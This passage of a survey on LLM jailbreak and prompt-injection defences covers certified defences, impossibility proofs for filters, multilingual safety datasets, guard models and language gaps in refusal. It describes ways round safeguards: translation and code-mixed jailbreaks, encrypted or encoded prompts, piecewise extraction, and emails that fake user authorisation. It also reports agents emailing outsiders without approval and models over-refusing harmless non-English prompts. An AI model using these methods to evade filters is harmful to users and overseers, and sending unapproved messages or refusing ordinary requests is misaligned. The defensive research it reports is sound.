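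### Erase-and-check

The simplest certificate covers attacks that add text to the end of a harmful request, like the strings that Zou and colleagues found. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called erase-and-check, which uses an ordinary safety classifier $F$, where $F(P) = 1$ if it classifies the prompt $P$ as harmful and 0 otherwise. The method runs $F$ on the full prompt and on $d$ shortened versions, which omit the last token, the last two, and so on up to the last $d$. It blocks the prompt if $F$ flags any of these $d+1$ texts.

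Suppose that a harmful request has 12 tokens, and an attacker adds five more that make $F$ judge the whole prompt harmless. With $d = 10$, one of the shortened versions is the original request. If $F$ flags that request on its own, it will flag it here too, whatever the five tokens were. So for every ending $a$ of at most $d$ tokens,

$$\text{EC}(P + a) \ge F(P),$$

where EC is the verdict of erase-and-check. It therefore catches at least as large a share of attacked requests as $F$ catches of plain ones. To find the guaranteed share, a developer only has to test $F$ on plain harmful requests.

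Llama 2, prompted to act as the classifier, caught 92% of 520 harmful requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, caught all 120 in its test set. Without erase-and-check, an attacker could get every harmful request past DistilBERT by adding 12 well-chosen tokens. Both classifiers still passed at least 97% of harmless requests when used with erase-and-check. The guarantee does not cover the 8% of harmful requests that Llama 2 missed, or endings longer than $d$.

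The number of checks rises quickly if the attacker can add text elsewhere. To cover one block of up to $d$ tokens anywhere in a prompt of $n$ tokens, the software must try removing every such block, which takes $1 + \sum_{j=1}^{d}(n-j+1)$ checks. If the added tokens may be scattered, it must try removing every set of up to $d$ tokens, which takes $\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{n}{j}$ checks. For a prompt of 100 tokens, the numbers of checks are as follows.

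| Where the attacker adds tokens | Up to 2 tokens | Up to 6 tokens | Up to 20 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At the end | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 200 | 586 | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | 5,051 | 1.3 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ |

In Kumar and colleagues' tests, covering six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt with DistilBERT, and those prompts must have been far shorter than 100 tokens. Each extra check also raises the chance of wrongly flagging a harmless request. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions still caught over 90% of attacks that add text to the end of a prompt, but this shortcut has no guarantee.

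### Randomised smoothing

Optimised attack strings often stop working if a few characters change, and randomised smoothing relies on this. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) makes $N$ copies of a prompt and randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a judge decides which answers are harmful. The software then returns an answer from the larger group, harmful or harmless, with ties counting as harmless.

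If $\alpha$ is the chance that the attack fails on one altered copy, the defence succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

With ten copies, this probability is 99.4% if $\alpha = 0.8$ but only 37% if $\alpha = 0.4$, because voting amplifies whichever result is more likely. To calculate $\alpha$, Robey and colleagues assume that the attack string stops working exactly when at least $k$ of its characters change. Then $\alpha$ is the chance that the random changes affect at least $k$ characters of the string.

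In tests with more than six copies of each prompt, SmoothLLM cut the success rate of attacks using optimised strings from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. It runs the model once for each copy, and the altered text makes the model less accurate. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

The bound is weaker than the one for erase-and-check because it depends on an assumption about the attack. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested that assumption and found that the attack's success rate declines gradually as more characters change. For one kind of change on Llama 2, the rate after $k$ changes roughly followed $0.292e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$, which never falls below 1.3%. They therefore assume only that an attack string with at least $k$ changed characters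 still works with probability at most $\varepsilon$.

For $\varepsilon = 5\%$, their curve gives $k = 6$. If the string makes up 100 of a prompt's 240 characters and the software changes 24 of the 240, at least six of the changes fall within the string about 98% of the time. So $\alpha$ is at least $0.98 \times 0.95$, or 93%, and the defence's calculated success rate with ten copies is above 99.9%.

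That figure is no more reliable than the estimate of $\varepsilon$, which comes from existing attacks on a small model, none of them adapted to the defence. The estimate is also an average over many strings. If 5% of strings survived almost any change and the rest survived none, voting would not stop the 5%, so the defence would succeed about 95% of the time however many copies it used.

Other smoothing methods need no assumption about how fragile the attack is. Suppose the software keeps only ten random tokens of a 100-token prompt, and the attacker has changed three tokens. A sample contains none of the three with probability $\binom{97}{10}/\binom{100}{10}$, or about 73%, so the attack can change the share of samples that a classifier flags, over many samples, by at most about 27 percentage points. If the classifier flags 90% of samples from the original prompt, it will still flag at least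 about 63% after the attack.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this argument and trains the model to cope with the missing words. On Llama 3, this cut the success rate of optimised strings from 84.2% to 1.2% and kept 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless requests. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) shows how to calculate the worst case for any smoothed defence by treating it as a knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items that fit within a limit). *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents a guaranteed method that also works on closed models, and *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) extends certificates to whole conversations.

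### Why rewording escapes the certificates

These certificates measure an attack by the number of characters or tokens it adds or changes. An attacker who rewrites or translates the whole request changes nearly all of them. Erase-and-check then loses its guarantee because none of the shortened versions it checks is the original request, and Kumar and colleagues leave such attacks to future work. Certificates that cover only a limited number of changed tokens also fail, because a full rewrite exceeds that limit.

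SmoothLLM's assumption fails for attacks written in fluent sentences, because a model can usually understand them even with a few letters wrong. Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM against PAIR, an attack in which a language model rewords the request. The defence cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only halved it on Vicuna and GPT-4. A certificate against rewording would have to cover every text with the same meaning, which would require a definition of that set precise enough for a proof.

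### Undecidable programs, codes and harmless parts

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives three arguments against perfect filters. The first concerns text that contains computer programs. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is acceptable. For example, a program might run a long calculation and delete the user's files if the calculation ever finishes. A perfect filter would have to determine whether it finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this. Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, so, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, it does not strictly apply to real computers. A filter can also block every program it cannot analyse, though it would then refuse many harmless ones.

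The second argument does apply to texts of limited length. A user can ask the model to write its answer in a code, and for any harmful text and any harmless one, some code turns the first into the second. If a text counts as harmful whenever its reader can decode something harmful from it, a filter that reads only the answer and does not know the code must block everything or nothing.

This proof rules out a perfect filter that checks only answers. Glukhov and colleagues note that it does not cover filters that also check the request. Anthropic's exchange classifier is one such filter.

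In the third argument, the attacker assembles a harmful answer from harmless parts. For example, ransomware needs a function that encrypts files, and so does backup software. An attacker can request the parts in separate conversations, and a filter that judges each conversation on its own cannot stop this without also blocking legitimate requests for the same parts. In the extreme case, a model that may only answer yes or no could reveal a forbidden text one bit at a time.

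At eight bits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 questions, so an attack that no filter can rule out may still take a lot of work. The attacker usually also has to know how the parts fit together, which a novice would not. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem and use access controls and monitoring. Monitoring can connect requests only if they come from one account or from accounts that the company can link.

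### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Developers usually want a filter to need much less computation than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no such filter can catch every harmful prompt. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to set but slow to solve. One such puzzle is to compute

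$$r^{2^t} \bmod n, \qquad n = pq,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are large primes. Cryptographers believe that anyone who does not know the primes has to square $r$ $t$ times in succession, and that extra processors do not help. Whoever chose the primes can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent $2^t$ with its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$.

For example, with $p=5$, $q=7$, $r=2$ and $t=5$, repeated squaring modulo 35 gives 4, 16, 11, 16 and 11. Since $(p-1)(q-1) = 24$, the shortcut reduces the exponent from 32 to 8, and $2^8 = 256$ also leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 35. The shortcut saves little work here, but it saves an enormous amount when $t$ is in the billions.

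The attacker encrypts a harmful request using the puzzle's solution as the key. A small language model then writes an innocent-looking prompt, choosing its words using the puzzle and the encrypted request in place of the usual random numbers. The protected model recovers both from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that cannot run for $t$ steps cannot tell the prompt from ordinary text.

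The proof shows only that such models exist. Ordinary chatbots do not search their prompts for encrypted orders, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model is contrived. But they argue that weaknesses once considered artificial have led to real attacks, such as a theft of over $60 million from Ethereum users in 2016.

Even with such a model, an output filter could catch a plainly harmful answer. Ball and colleagues separately prove a limit on output filters. The proof holds even if the filter uses more computation than the model, but it assumes that the harm in an answer is very hard to recognise. Both results apply to filters outside the model, so they do not rule out training or linear probes as defences. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to a model's internals.

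Two proofs from 2026 have similar limits. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) considers software that rewrites prompts before the model reads them. It gives a computer-checked proof that such software cannot make every output safe if it leaves all safe prompts unchanged and always rewrites similar prompts in similar ways. When prompts vary gradually from safe to unsafe, software that leaves every prompt below the danger threshold unchanged must, by continuity, also leave a prompt exactly on the threshold unchanged. The theorem does not apply to a filter that refuses prompts above a certain score, because the filter's response changes abruptly at that score.

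*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that a model that processes instructions and data in the same way cannot be guaranteed to keep them apart. It recommends combining several imperfect defences, and using sandboxes and restricted privileges to limit the damage from successful attacks.

### Instructions that may or may not be legitimate

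For prompt injection, even unlimited computation might not be enough. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that the legitimacy of an instruction often depends on facts the agent cannot check. Suppose that an email from a landlord gives a new account number for the rent. The landlord may have changed banks, or a thief may have taken over the landlord's mailbox and sent an identical message. If everything the agent can observe is the same in both cases, it must pay with the same probability $p$ in both. Then

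$$\underbrace{p}_{\text{pays the thief}} + \underbrace{(1-p)}_{\text{withholds rent from the landlord}} = 1,$$

so at least one of the two errors has a probability of 50% or more.

This rules out a perfect policy only where the agent cannot tell the two cases apart, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian do not claim that this happens in every product. In this example, a phone call to the landlord would settle the question, but they doubt that such checks can cover every false story an attacker might invent. Still, the two errors are rarely equally serious. Paying the rent a day late, after asking the user, does far less harm than paying a thief, so an agent can sensibly refuse all unconfirmed changes of account.

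Their experiments show that current agents easily accept such stories. They gave an email assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 tasks that did not authorise any replies, such as summarising the inbox. An attacking model wrote emails that made a reply seem authorised, most often by inventing an earlier message from the user. With three series of up to 15 attempts each, it succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for emails it had not refined. However, the assistant was instructed not to ask the user before sending, which ruled out the most obvious check.

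A clear rule helped in another of their tests, which had no attacker. A colleague's message asked the agent to do a permitted task and also to email an outsider, which the user had not approved. GPT-5.4 emailed the outsider in 34% of 100 scenarios and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.4 never emailed the outsider, but GPT-5.2 still did in 12% of scenarios. Ordinary software that held every outside email for approval would have caught those emails too, but it would also have interrupted the user over legitimate ones.

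## Safety data and protection in languages other than English

Certificates that cover only a few changed words do not protect against translated requests, so protection in other languages depends mainly on the data developers use to train and test their models. Most of that data is in English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed safety papers from the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences on language technology. Of 218 papers, 169 (78%) covered only English.

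### The public datasets

Most multilingual safety sets consist of prompts translated from English. For MultiJail, people translated 315 harmful English prompts into nine other languages. These range from high-resource languages such as Chinese and Italian, which have plenty of text for training models, to three low-resource ones, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese (*Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe*, 2026). A low-resource language can still have many speakers. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages that are scarce in training data, although more than 1.2 billion people speak them.

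Machine translation is cheaper than human translation but less reliable. Professionals proofread the machine translations twice for XSafety, the test set in *All Languages Matter* (2023). *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024), which introduced M-ALERT, reports that some of the language models first tried as translators answered in English instead of French, or replied to the prompt instead of translating it.

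Fewer sets contain text that people wrote in the language itself. For the Aya red-teaming set, described in *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), people wrote harmful prompts in eight languages and labelled each harm as global or local. *LinguaSafe* (2025) mixes translations, adaptations and original text. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) combines machine translations with real chatbot conversations. For *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), native speakers translated prompts into Korean and replaced American places and institutions with Korean ones. Nvidia's Nemotron set, described in *BabelSafe* (2026), also adapts some prompts to local cultures.

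| Set | Contents | Origin of the text | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 3,150 prompts in 10 languages | Human translation from English | Testing |
| XSafety | 28,000 prompts in 10 languages | Machine translation with professional proofreading | Testing |
| Aya red-teaming set | Harmful prompts in 8 languages | People writing in each language | Testing |
| M-ALERT | 75,000 prompts in 5 European languages | Machine translation | Testing |
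| PolyGuardMix | 1.91 million exchanges in 17 languages | 77% machine translation, the rest real conversations | Training |
| PolyGuardPrompts | 29,000 exchanges in 17 languages | Machine translation, with a sample checked by people | Testing |
| LinguaSafe | 45,000 entries in 12 languages | Translated, adapted and original text | Testing |
| Nemotron-Safety-Guard-Dataset-v3 | 386,000 examples in 9 languages | Translated English data, some of it culturally adapted | Training and testing |
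| IndicSafe | 6,000 prompts in 12 South Asian languages | Prompts on local subjects, translated into each language | Testing |
| ROK-FORTRESS | 1,235 tasks in English and Korean | Human translation and adaptation | Testing |

Kumar and colleagues released PolyGuard's data under the ODC-BY licence, which lets anyone reuse it if they credit the source. Some smaller sets cover a single language, such as Polish in *PL-Guard* (2025) and Albanian in *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026). African languages get little separate attention, and *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) points out that earlier reviews group them with other low-resource languages.

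### What translation leaves out

A safety test translated from English covers only the harms that its original writers thought of. It will not contain an insult for a minority in one country, a question about evading a local law, or the indirect phrases speakers use to hint at something forbidden. *XL-SafetyBench* instead uses 25 categories of harm for each country, derived from that country's institutions, online platforms and laws. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, a review of 37 test sets, found that developers commonly rely on translated English prompts and make little use of local categories of harm.

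Translation can also introduce errors into prompts. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers to rate all 945 of MultiJail's Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts. The raters found 40 translations poor or unintelligible and noted clear problems in another 66. Together, these made up 11% of the prompts, even though people had translated them by hand. One prompt about hot-wiring a car had become a prompt about warming it up, which a model could understand correctly and answer without doing harm.

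Some of the English originals are also questionable. A language model judged 45 of the 315 to be harmless or mostly harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. Refusing to answer that question still counts as a safe response.

Checking translations requires people who speak the language and are willing to read harmful text. Kumar and colleagues paid three annotators to check 50 examples in each language. The majority nearly always gave a translation the same verdict as the English original, so translation had rarely changed whether an example counted as harmful. But the annotators often disagreed with each other about what was harmful, with an agreement score of 0.46 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). For *MrGuard* (2025), another multilingual guard model, a single volunteer checked each language.

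Automatic graders have trouble too. Lee and colleagues tested 24 versions of language models as graders and compared panels of three with human verdicts. They used the F1 score, which combines the share $R$ of harmful items that a grader catches with the share $P$ of its alarms that are correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The best panel of grader models for the original English answers scored 0.882, and the best panel for translated Korean scored 0.810. The best English panel fell to 0.754 on prompts that were both translated and adapted to Korea. The researchers therefore chose a panel with one Korean, one American and one Chinese model, which scored between 0.783 and 0.864 on all four versions of the prompts. A team that uses a grader chosen on an English test for other languages could easily mistake the grader's errors for a difference between the models being tested.

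### Prompt injection data

Nearly all multilingual safety data consists of harmful requests. Very little of it covers prompt injection, and hardly any of that is in low-resource languages.

The largest collection of real injections is in *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Perplexity and two universities. It contains 38,675 web pages with an injection, each paired with a clean copy. Most of the injections come from pages that a browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. About 89% of the injections are at least partly in English, and the table shows how few are in some other languages.

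| Language | Pages | Injections | Injections in the test portion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 29,999 | 34,457 | 8,350 |
| Spanish | 2,338 | 1,475 | 314 |
| Russian | 3,210 | 708 | 123 |
| Chinese | 1,486 | 340 | 73 |
| Japanese | 840 | 85 | 17 |
| Hindi | 365 | 18 | 4 |
| Bengali | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Swahili | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Attackers may write in Hindi more often than these numbers indicate. Chen and colleagues collected pages that the agent's own injection classifier or a list of 25 text patterns had flagged, then kept those that three language models judged to contain an injection. If these filters work better in English, the collection will miss injections in other languages.

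Chen and colleagues report detection scores for the whole set, not by language. A separate score for Hindi would mean very little, because the test portion contains only four Hindi injections. A detector that caught all four could still have a true miss rate as high as 53%, the 95% upper bound for four trials.

In about a quarter of the pairs, the injection and the page have no language in common, usually because an English instruction appears on a page in another language. A detector trained on these pages might learn to treat the change of language as a warning sign. An attacker could avoid this sign by writing the instruction in the page's language.

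*MIPIAD* (2026) has far more examples, with 1,431,400 in English and Bengali, but much less variety. Its attacks consist of 125 English texts, five in each of 25 categories, and their machine translations into Bengali, inserted at the start, middle or end of many documents. A detector that learned to recognise the machine-translated texts would do well on the test but might miss an injection written by a Bengali speaker.

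*Hidden in Memory* (2026) tests whether attacks that plant false memories in an agent also work outside English. It covers 20 languages, including Amharic, Igbo and Scottish Gaelic, but with only ten documents in each. Ten documents could reveal a total failure of a defence, but not a moderate difference between languages.

### How models respond in different languages

In 2023, translation was an effective jailbreak by itself. *AlbanianLLMSafety* describes how researchers used Google Translate to put harmful English requests into several low-resource languages, and 79% of the requests got past GPT-4's safeguards in at least one of those languages. Yong and colleagues cite results from XSafety in which ChatGPT responded safely to 99.0% of prompts in English but only 62.6% in Bengali. According to *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), jailbreaks of two later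 models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2, also tended to succeed more often in lower-resource languages.

More recent results are less uniform. Zhang and colleagues ran MultiJail on 16 closed models, most of them with four settings for how randomly the model chooses its words, giving 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, producing 1.9 million responses in total. The rates below are averages for single attempts across all ten languages.

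| Model family | Attack success rate, lowest to highest | Configurations that failed most often in English |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude | 2.3–4.4% | 2 of 5 |
| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0% | 4 of 4 |
| GPT | 4.2–6.6% | None |
| Gemini | 3.5–11.8% | None |
| Grok | 5.3–28.1% | 16 of 16 |

GPT models were often most vulnerable in Swahili or Javanese, as the earlier research would predict. Grok was most vulnerable in English, with an average attack success rate of 22.0%, compared with 12.3% in Bengali. With reasoning switched off, the rates were 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali.

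Zhang and colleagues had another model check whether Grok had failed to understand the Bengali prompts well enough to give a harmful answer. Signs of this appeared in only 2.2% of Grok's responses, and correcting for them changed the success rates by less than one percentage point. When the researchers repeated the test on XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations failed most often in English, including eight GPT configurations that had not done so in the earlier test. The pattern is therefore not limited to one test set or one company, though which models show it depends on the test. Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for the pattern.

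This was a static test, and the best and worst performers in each family were mostly small, inexpensive models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The results provide little evidence about the largest models or about attackers who adapt their prompts to a language.

Two languages can also have the same average attack success rate on single attempts but differ in how much repeated attempts help an attacker. Suppose that the average is 5% in both. In the first language, the model always answers the same 5% of harmful prompts and never answers the rest. In the second, every prompt has a 5% chance of being answered on each attempt. After ten independent attempts at each prompt, the attacker has succeeded on 5% of prompts in the first language and about 40% in the second. Zhang and colleagues found that models were more likely in low-resource languages to answer the same prompt safely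 on some attempts and unsafely on others. Repeated attempts would therefore probably help an attacker more in a low-resource language such as Javanese than in English, even where the averages are the same.

To find out where the failures come from, they borrowed a method from educational testing, which separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of each question. The chance that model $j$ responds safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$ is

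$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big).$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's general resistance, and $\delta_{jL}$ adjusts it for the language. $\beta_i$ is the prompt's difficulty in English, $\gamma_L$ is the general difficulty of the language, and $\tau_{iL}$ is any extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. The factor $\alpha_i$ measures how well the prompt separates more resistant models from less resistant ones.

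The term $\tau_{iL}$ matters most here because it shows where a translated prompt is more likely to get an unsafe answer than the model and language would suggest. The average $\tau$ was 0.582 for badly translated prompts and 0.125 for well-translated ones. If $\alpha_i$ is 1 and the other terms add up to 2, these averages give a 19.5% chance of an unsafe answer for a badly translated prompt and 13.3% for a well-translated one. But since few prompts were badly translated, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$.

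Some accurate translations were also unusually hard for models to resist. Native speakers examined 30 of the most extreme cases and found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American slur or institution. In some cases the request sounded less threatening in the other language. The share of prompts with a clear extra difficulty was 44% in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages.

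### Korean, South Asian languages and mixed text

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of language from that of local content. They gave 14 models jailbreak prompts about national security and public safety, in English and Korean, some set in the United States and others in Korea. A panel of models scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how many harmful details it contained, giving more weight to the more dangerous ones.

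Answers to the Korean prompts scored about 10 points lower on average than answers to the English versions, and moving a prompt's setting to Korea lowered the score by about 4 more points. The models seemed safer in Korean, but this may be partly because the tricks lost some of their force in translation, since red-teamers had refined the prompts in English against American models.

To check whether Korean only seemed safer because jailbreak prompts translated poorly, Lee and colleagues removed the jailbreak techniques and asked for the same harmful information in one or two plain sentences. Five closed models complied 4.5 percentage points less often in Korean than in English, while five general-purpose open-weight models complied 6.0 points more often in Korean. For the open models, the apparent safety of Korean therefore came largely from poorly translated prompts. The study did not test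 jailbreaks refined in Korean, which might succeed considerably more often than these results suggest. In work on two other Korean test sets that Lee and colleagues discuss, CAGE and KSAFE-MM, adapting prompts to Korea made attacks more successful.

The closed models' caution also leads them to refuse harmless prompts. Each harmful prompt in the set has a harmless counterpart on a similar subject, and some models refused up to about twice as many of the harmless prompts in Korean as in English.

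Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found similar inconsistency in South Asia. They gave ten models the same prompts in 12 languages, on subjects such as caste, religion and health. Some models refused harmless prompts in low-resource scripts, while others gave unsafe answers. The share of responses judged safe varied by more than 17% between languages, and verdicts on the same prompt agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time.

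That last figure may overstate the problem. If agreement means the same verdict in all 12 languages, a model that gave its usual verdict 84% of the time in each language would give matching verdicts on only $0.84^{12}$, or about 12%, of prompts. A user of any one of these languages would still see a 16% failure rate.

Developers often publish only an average across languages. Anthropic, for example, reports that Mythos 5 refused an average of 0.03% of harmless questions across seven languages. A model with that average could refuse 0.21% in one language and none in the other six.

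People also mix languages in one sentence, or write one language in another's script. Yong and colleagues mention Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters and numerals. Few tests cover this kind of text, and one of them, CSRT, has only 315 prompts. *Minionese*, a newer test set with 18 languages, compares plain translation with mixed languages and changed scripts. Mixing languages remained an effective attack even with the lowest-resource languages, while the effect of writing a language in different letters depended on the script. A filter that first identifies a message's language and then picks a classifier for it would have particular trouble with such text, because the text has no single correct language label.

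### Guard models in other languages

Guard models are usually smaller than the models they protect, and many were trained on little data outside English. Kumar and colleagues compared several guard models on MultiJail and XSafety, using two sets of labels for what counts as harmful. The table gives F1 scores as percentages for one set; the other gave very similar results.

| Guard model | MultiJail, English | MultiJail, other languages | XSafety, English | XSafety, other languages |
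|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.9 | 78.1 | 60.8 | 25.7 |
| DuoGuard | 89.2 | 41.8 | 61.2 | 26.0 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 82.6 | 66.9 | 58.0 | 22.5 |
| Google's moderation service | 83.1 | 80.9 | 50.4 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 93.9 | 86.4 | 72.1 | 35.3 |
| PolyGuard, 0.5 billion parameters | 94.4 | 73.6 | 70.3 | 33.2 |

DuoGuard did better than Llama Guard 3 in English but much worse in other languages, so an English score is a poor basis for choosing a guard model for worldwide use. The performance gap between the two PolyGuard models is also much larger outside English. Small models take less computation, which matters because a guard has to run on every message, but here the loss in performance mostly affected speakers of other languages.

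F1 scores make the gaps look smaller than they are. If a guard raises no false alarms, an F1 score of 66.9% means it caught only half of the harmful prompts, and a score of 41.8% means it caught about a quarter.

Gaps in language coverage don't explain the results on XSafety. PolyGuard's training data covers eight of XSafety's nine languages other than English, yet its score fell by half. Kumar and colleagues suggest this is because XSafety's prompts are shorter than those PolyGuard trained on, but the English prompts are presumably just as short. Scores on XSafety fell for every guard model in the table, so some of the drop may come from the translations or the labels.

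*PL-Guard* lists eight languages that Llama Guard supports: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. These include only two of the nine non-English languages in MultiJail, but Llama Guard 3 scored less than two points lower outside English. Some ability evidently carries over to languages that a developer has not prepared for.

This is less true of very small classifiers. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) reports that Prompt-Guard-86M, a detector with 86 million parameters, performs worse on translated prompts.

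### Why English safety training carries over only partly

A model that has learned to refuse in English does not have to relearn refusal for each language or subject. Zhang and colleagues analysed which prompts their models refused and found that one common factor explained far more of the variation than any other, so a model that resisted one kind of harm generally resisted the rest. They take this as a sign that refusals mostly share one mechanism inside the model, which agrees with studies of models' activations.

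Requests in other languages may not reliably trigger that mechanism. Models represent abstract ideas more similarly across languages than they do physical objects and actions. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that translation added more difficulty to prompts about theft and weapons than to prompts about discrimination. A model might understand a Swahili question about a weapon well enough to answer it, but represent it too differently from the English examples in its safety training to refuse it. This would be an instance of mismatched generalization, though the evidence here is correlational.

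*MPO* (2025) measures the problem more directly. Its authors took pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same question, translated 100 of them into each test language, and compared how strongly three small open-weight models preferred the safe answer. In simplified form, the gap in language $L$ is

$$G_L = \log p_\theta(y_{\text{safe}} \mid x_L) - \log p_\theta(y_{\text{unsafe}} \mid x_L).$$

A gap of 3 between the log-probabilities of the safe and unsafe answers would make the safe one 20 times as likely, while a gap of 0.5 would make it only 1.6 times as likely. With a gap that small, a slight change of wording could make the unsafe answer the more likely one. The gaps were significantly smaller in lower-resource languages, and attacks tended to succeed more often where the gap was small. Refusal training in English had widened the gap mostly in the languages the models already handled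 best.

### What improves protection

The most direct remedy is to translate the training data. PolyGuard's larger model, trained mostly on machine translations, scored 87.1% on harmful requests in its own 17-language test, compared with 68.0% for Llama Guard 3. That test favours PolyGuard because it comes from the same English source as most of the training data. But the larger model also beat the other developers' guards in the table on MultiJail, which comes from a different source. Kumar and colleagues also found that adding real conversations to the training data made the guard more reliable on unfamiliar text, including text that mixes languages. However, PolyGuard's 17 training languages do not include Bengali, Swahili or Javanese, which MultiJail classed among the languages with the fewest resources.

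Poor translation can spoil safety data, especially jailbreaks, which may stop working when their wording changes. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) describes software that translates English prompts into other languages and uses back-translation into English to select variants that keep the original's meaning and effect. The software then trains a detector to respond to the intention behind a prompt, regardless of its language.

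Other methods try to transfer protection from languages that already have it. *MPO* trains a model to favour safe answers in other languages about as strongly as it does in its strongest language. The method in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) needs only questions in each language, not example answers from people or other models. All of its multilingual questions came from XSafety, so XSafety can no longer serve as an independent test of the models trained on them. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* reports that a method called Soteria substantially reduced unsafe answers in 12 languages, including Tamil, Bengali and Telugu.

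Guard models can benefit in the same way. *CREST* (2025) groups related languages and trains a guard on only some of them. The larger version of the guard beat the others tested in most of five widely used European languages, although its training data did not include three of the five (French, Italian and Portuguese). It did nearly as well in low-resource languages it was not trained on as in those it was. This matters more than the European results because nobody is likely to collect good safety data for several thousand languages. But an average over a few tested languages cannot show how well the guard would do in the rest. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open guard for prompts, therefore tracked the guard's errors in each language during development, counting missed harmful prompts separately from blocked harmless ones.

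A developer can also leave the guard as it is and translate each message into English before checking it. *Sentra-Guard* (2025) does this. Without a defence, attacks in English, French, Spanish, Arabic and Hindi succeeded 78.5% to 93.5% of the time against four older models. Sentra-Guard detected more than 94% of the attacks in each language. The tests used a fixed set of attacks, in five languages that machines translate well.

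In a low-resource language, the guard would depend on a much weaker translator. If the translator turns a question about hot-wiring a car into one about warming it up, the guard will pass it, but the main model reads the original and may understand it. Translating every message also takes time and computation.

The method in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* avoids this step. It converts each prompt into a list of numbers that stays similar when the same meaning appears in another language, and compares it with a stored collection $C$ of known attacks. The prompt $x$ looks suspicious if

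$$\max_{c \in C} \cos\big(\phi(x), \phi(c)\big)$$

is high, where $\phi$ does the conversion. The collection can be entirely in English, and developers can use it with a closed model because it needs no access to the model's parameters. It relies on new attacks having a similar meaning to old ones, and on $\phi$ working in the language concerned, which is again least certain where training text is scarce.

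Each of these remedies can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In the KSAFE-MM tests that Lee and colleagues discuss, the Korean model HyperCLOVA X had the lowest attack success rate on prompts about Korean culture, but also the highest refusal rate. Without also testing harmless prompts in Korean, a developer could not tell whether such a model had learned to recognise harmful requests or to refuse Korean prompts in general.

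## Turning a research defence into a product

Researchers tested prototypes of most of the defences described so far, often on a few hundred cases. A company that wants to use a defence in a product also has to consider how much delay and computation it adds and how much harmless work it interrupts. Somebody has to maintain its code and write its rules, and outsiders will try to break it.

### Where prototypes fall short

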